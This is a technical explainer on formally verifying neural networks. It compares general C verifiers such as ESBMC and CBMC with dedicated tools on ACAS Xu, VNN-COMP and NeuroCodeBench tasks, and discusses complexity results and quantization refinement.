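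A linear bound also describes a whole region of inputs at once, because nearby inputs give nearby outputs. At the bit level, nearby numbers can look very different. For example, 0.99999994 and 1 are adjacent in single precision, but 24 of their 32 bits differ. A SAT solver therefore has to derive from individual clauses what a linear bound expresses in one inequality.

The search methods differ less. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses the same conflict-driven search as modern SAT and SMT solvers, including learning from contradictions. But its search decides which neurons are active and leaves the arithmetic to a component that computes bounds on real numbers. This suggests that arithmetic accounts for most of the software verifiers' disadvantage.

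### NP-complete and PSPACE-hard

Verifying a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete, while verifying a quantized one is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems. This difference may not explain the gap, though, because both results depend on their assumptions.

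The NP result concerns networks with rational weights and ReLU or similar piecewise-linear activations, and properties made of linear inequalities. A list of which ReLUs are active is enough to show that a counterexample exists. Fixing that list reduces the network to a linear function, and solving a linear program then shows in polynomial time whether some permitted input breaks the property. The problem is therefore in NP, and it is as hard as any problem in NP because the encoding in the previous section turns any logical formula into a network.

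Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE result for quantized networks. Their proof allows the property to be a bit-vector formula and the number of bits to grow with the problem. The bit width is written in binary, so 20 digits can specify a width of about a million bits. Writing down even one counterexample could then take an impractical amount of space.

Real devices use fixed widths such as 8 or 32 bits, so a counterexample is short, and one run of the program confirms it if the property is easy to evaluate. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore in NP for both floating-point and fixed-point programs. Verifying a 32-bit network is in the same worst-case complexity class as verifying a real-valued one, so the theorem does not explain why software verifiers fall behind on the networks engineers deploy.

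Sena and colleagues found that verification tended to take longer with finer number formats, which they saw as conflicting with the theory. But they compared different word lengths, whereas the theory compares quantized networks with real-valued ones. The theory also describes the worst case, which the two small networks they tested may not resemble.

### The ACAS Xu comparison

Sena and colleagues compared ESBMC directly with dedicated verifiers in 2021, and it did surprisingly well. They used ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its rules originally filled a table too large to store on board, so its designers compressed the table into 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine intervals of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs and five outputs, which are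 scores for the advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

The team checked property 1 on all 45 networks. This property holds if the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

| Tool | Networks proved safe | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 45 | almost the same for every network |
| Marabou | 32, with 13 timeouts | considerably slower than ESBMC |
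| Neurify, one thread | 45 | slower than ESBMC on 24 networks |
| Neurify, up to 22 processors | 45 | faster than ESBMC on most networks |

Neurify is a dedicated verifier that encloses each ReLU between linear bounds and splits the ReLU into cases where those bounds are too loose. It normally runs on many processors, but the researchers modified it to run on one because ESBMC uses only one.

The networks are smaller than the paper suggests. It describes layers of 300 neurons, but Kaulen and colleagues give 300 neurons in total, with 50 in each of six layers. They also list 13,000 parameters, which matches the 13,305 weights and biases in a network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. With layers of 300 neurons, the network would have about 455,000. ESBMC's result is therefore no evidence that it can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

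The tools also solved different problems. Marabou and Neurify analysed networks using real numbers, while ESBMC analysed a fixed-point version in the format ⟨28, 4⟩. The researchers chose 28 integer bits to avoid overflow, which left four bits for the fraction, so neighbouring numbers are 1/16 apart. With truncation, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. The fixed-point networks may behave quite differently from the originals, so a proof about one version does not cover the other.

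Such a coarse step can also remove most of the inputs. In the scaled form that the networks expect, property 1 allows these ranges:

| Input | Range | Multiples of 1/16 in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.6 to 0.68 | 1 |
| Angle to the other aircraft | −0.5 to 0.5 | 17 |
| Heading of the other aircraft | −0.5 to 0.5 | 17 |
| Own speed | 0.45 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | −0.5 to −0.45 | 1 |

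Only 17 × 17 = 289 combinations remain, and a simple loop could test them all instantly. If the researchers scaled the inputs this way, ESBMC's task was far easier than the other tools'. But their code needed 28 integer bits, which suggests that it handled much larger numbers, so they may have used unscaled inputs, such as distances in feet. The box would then contain many more points, but the weights would still be coarse.

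The choice of property also limits the result. The team picked property 1 because Marabou and Neurify timed out least often on it. All 45 networks satisfy this property, whereas the full benchmark has ten properties and 186 tasks, 47 of which have a counterexample.

Dedicated tools have also improved a great deal since then. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 tasks within the 116-second limit. nnenum took between 1.3 and 2 seconds on each of the first tasks in the published list, including about 0.9 seconds to start. ESBMC's lead over Marabou in 2021 was an achievement for a general C verifier, but it does not show how general and dedicated verifiers compare now.

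### Shared tasks

The tasks that NeuroCodeBench 2.0 took from VNN-COMP allow a more recent comparison, because the C programs come from the same ONNX files and properties. Dedicated verifiers had already settled all of these tasks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement learning tasks and none of the 35 probability density tasks, and the other software verifiers solved no tasks in either group. The networks are tiny by VNN-COMP standards, with two or three hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons.

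Even this comparison favors the dedicated tools, because the expected answers come from them and they therefore score 100% by construction. If one of them wrongly reported a network as safe, the benchmark would repeat the error, and a software verifier that found a real counterexample would be marked wrong. The software verifiers also had to model rounding, which the dedicated tools could ignore. The gap is far too large for label errors to explain, but part of it comes from the extra work of giving a more precise answer.

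The networks that encode logical formulas avoid the problem with the labels because their answers follow from their construction. Manino supplied a set of these networks to each competition. The two sets are similar but not identical, and the NeuroCodeBench networks have up to about 170,000 parameters, compared with 35,000 at VNN-COMP.

| Tool | Set | Tasks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
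| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA | VNN-COMP | 100 | 100 each | 0 |
| PyRAT | VNN-COMP | 100 | 59 | 0 |
| nnenum | VNN-COMP | 100 | 44 | 0 |
| CBMC | NeuroCodeBench | 96 | 41 | 24 |
| ESBMC | NeuroCodeBench | 96 | 16 | 0 |

The results of the two families of tools overlap more on this task than on the other shared tasks. PyRAT and nnenum each verified only 9 of the 50 safe networks, so even dedicated tools can struggle with formulas that require a lot of logical search. But the best dedicated tools solved every network, while ESBMC solved none with more than 706 parameters.

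Similar limits appear outside these benchmarks. In work on C2TACO, a tool that translates C loops into tensor algebra, the limit for proving matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent was 10 × 10 × 10. An input of that size has 1,000 numbers, while one VGG-16 image has 150,528. Manino and colleagues note that practitioners fall back on testing because of such limits.

### Finding the smallest safe number format

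A verifier that treats the network as a function on real numbers cannot be used directly to answer questions about the number format, such as how few bits a device can use before the network starts to make different decisions. Sena and colleagues proposed checking a set of properties at several word lengths and choosing the shortest one at which the verdicts have become stable. Stability matters because a property that is safe at one word length can be unsafe at a longer one. In their results, some properties were safe at 8 bits, unsafe at 9 and safe again at 12.

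Matos and colleagues took up the idea in 2024 and called it quantization refinement. A search proposes a compact format, and a verifier checks whether the quantized network makes the same decisions as the original. If the verifier finds an input on which the two networks disagree, the search adds that input to its requirements and proposes another format. The loop ends when the verifier proves that the networks agree on all permitted inputs.

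The formula for this check contains both networks, so it is larger than the one for a robustness property of either network alone. An engineer can reduce the computation by treating both networks as real-valued functions with rounded weights, which a dedicated verifier can handle, but this ignores the rounding of intermediate results. Manino and colleagues describe an earlier side-by-side comparison in which software verifiers timed out more often than dedicated ones, and the users made a similar compromise by switching to a model with unlimited precision.
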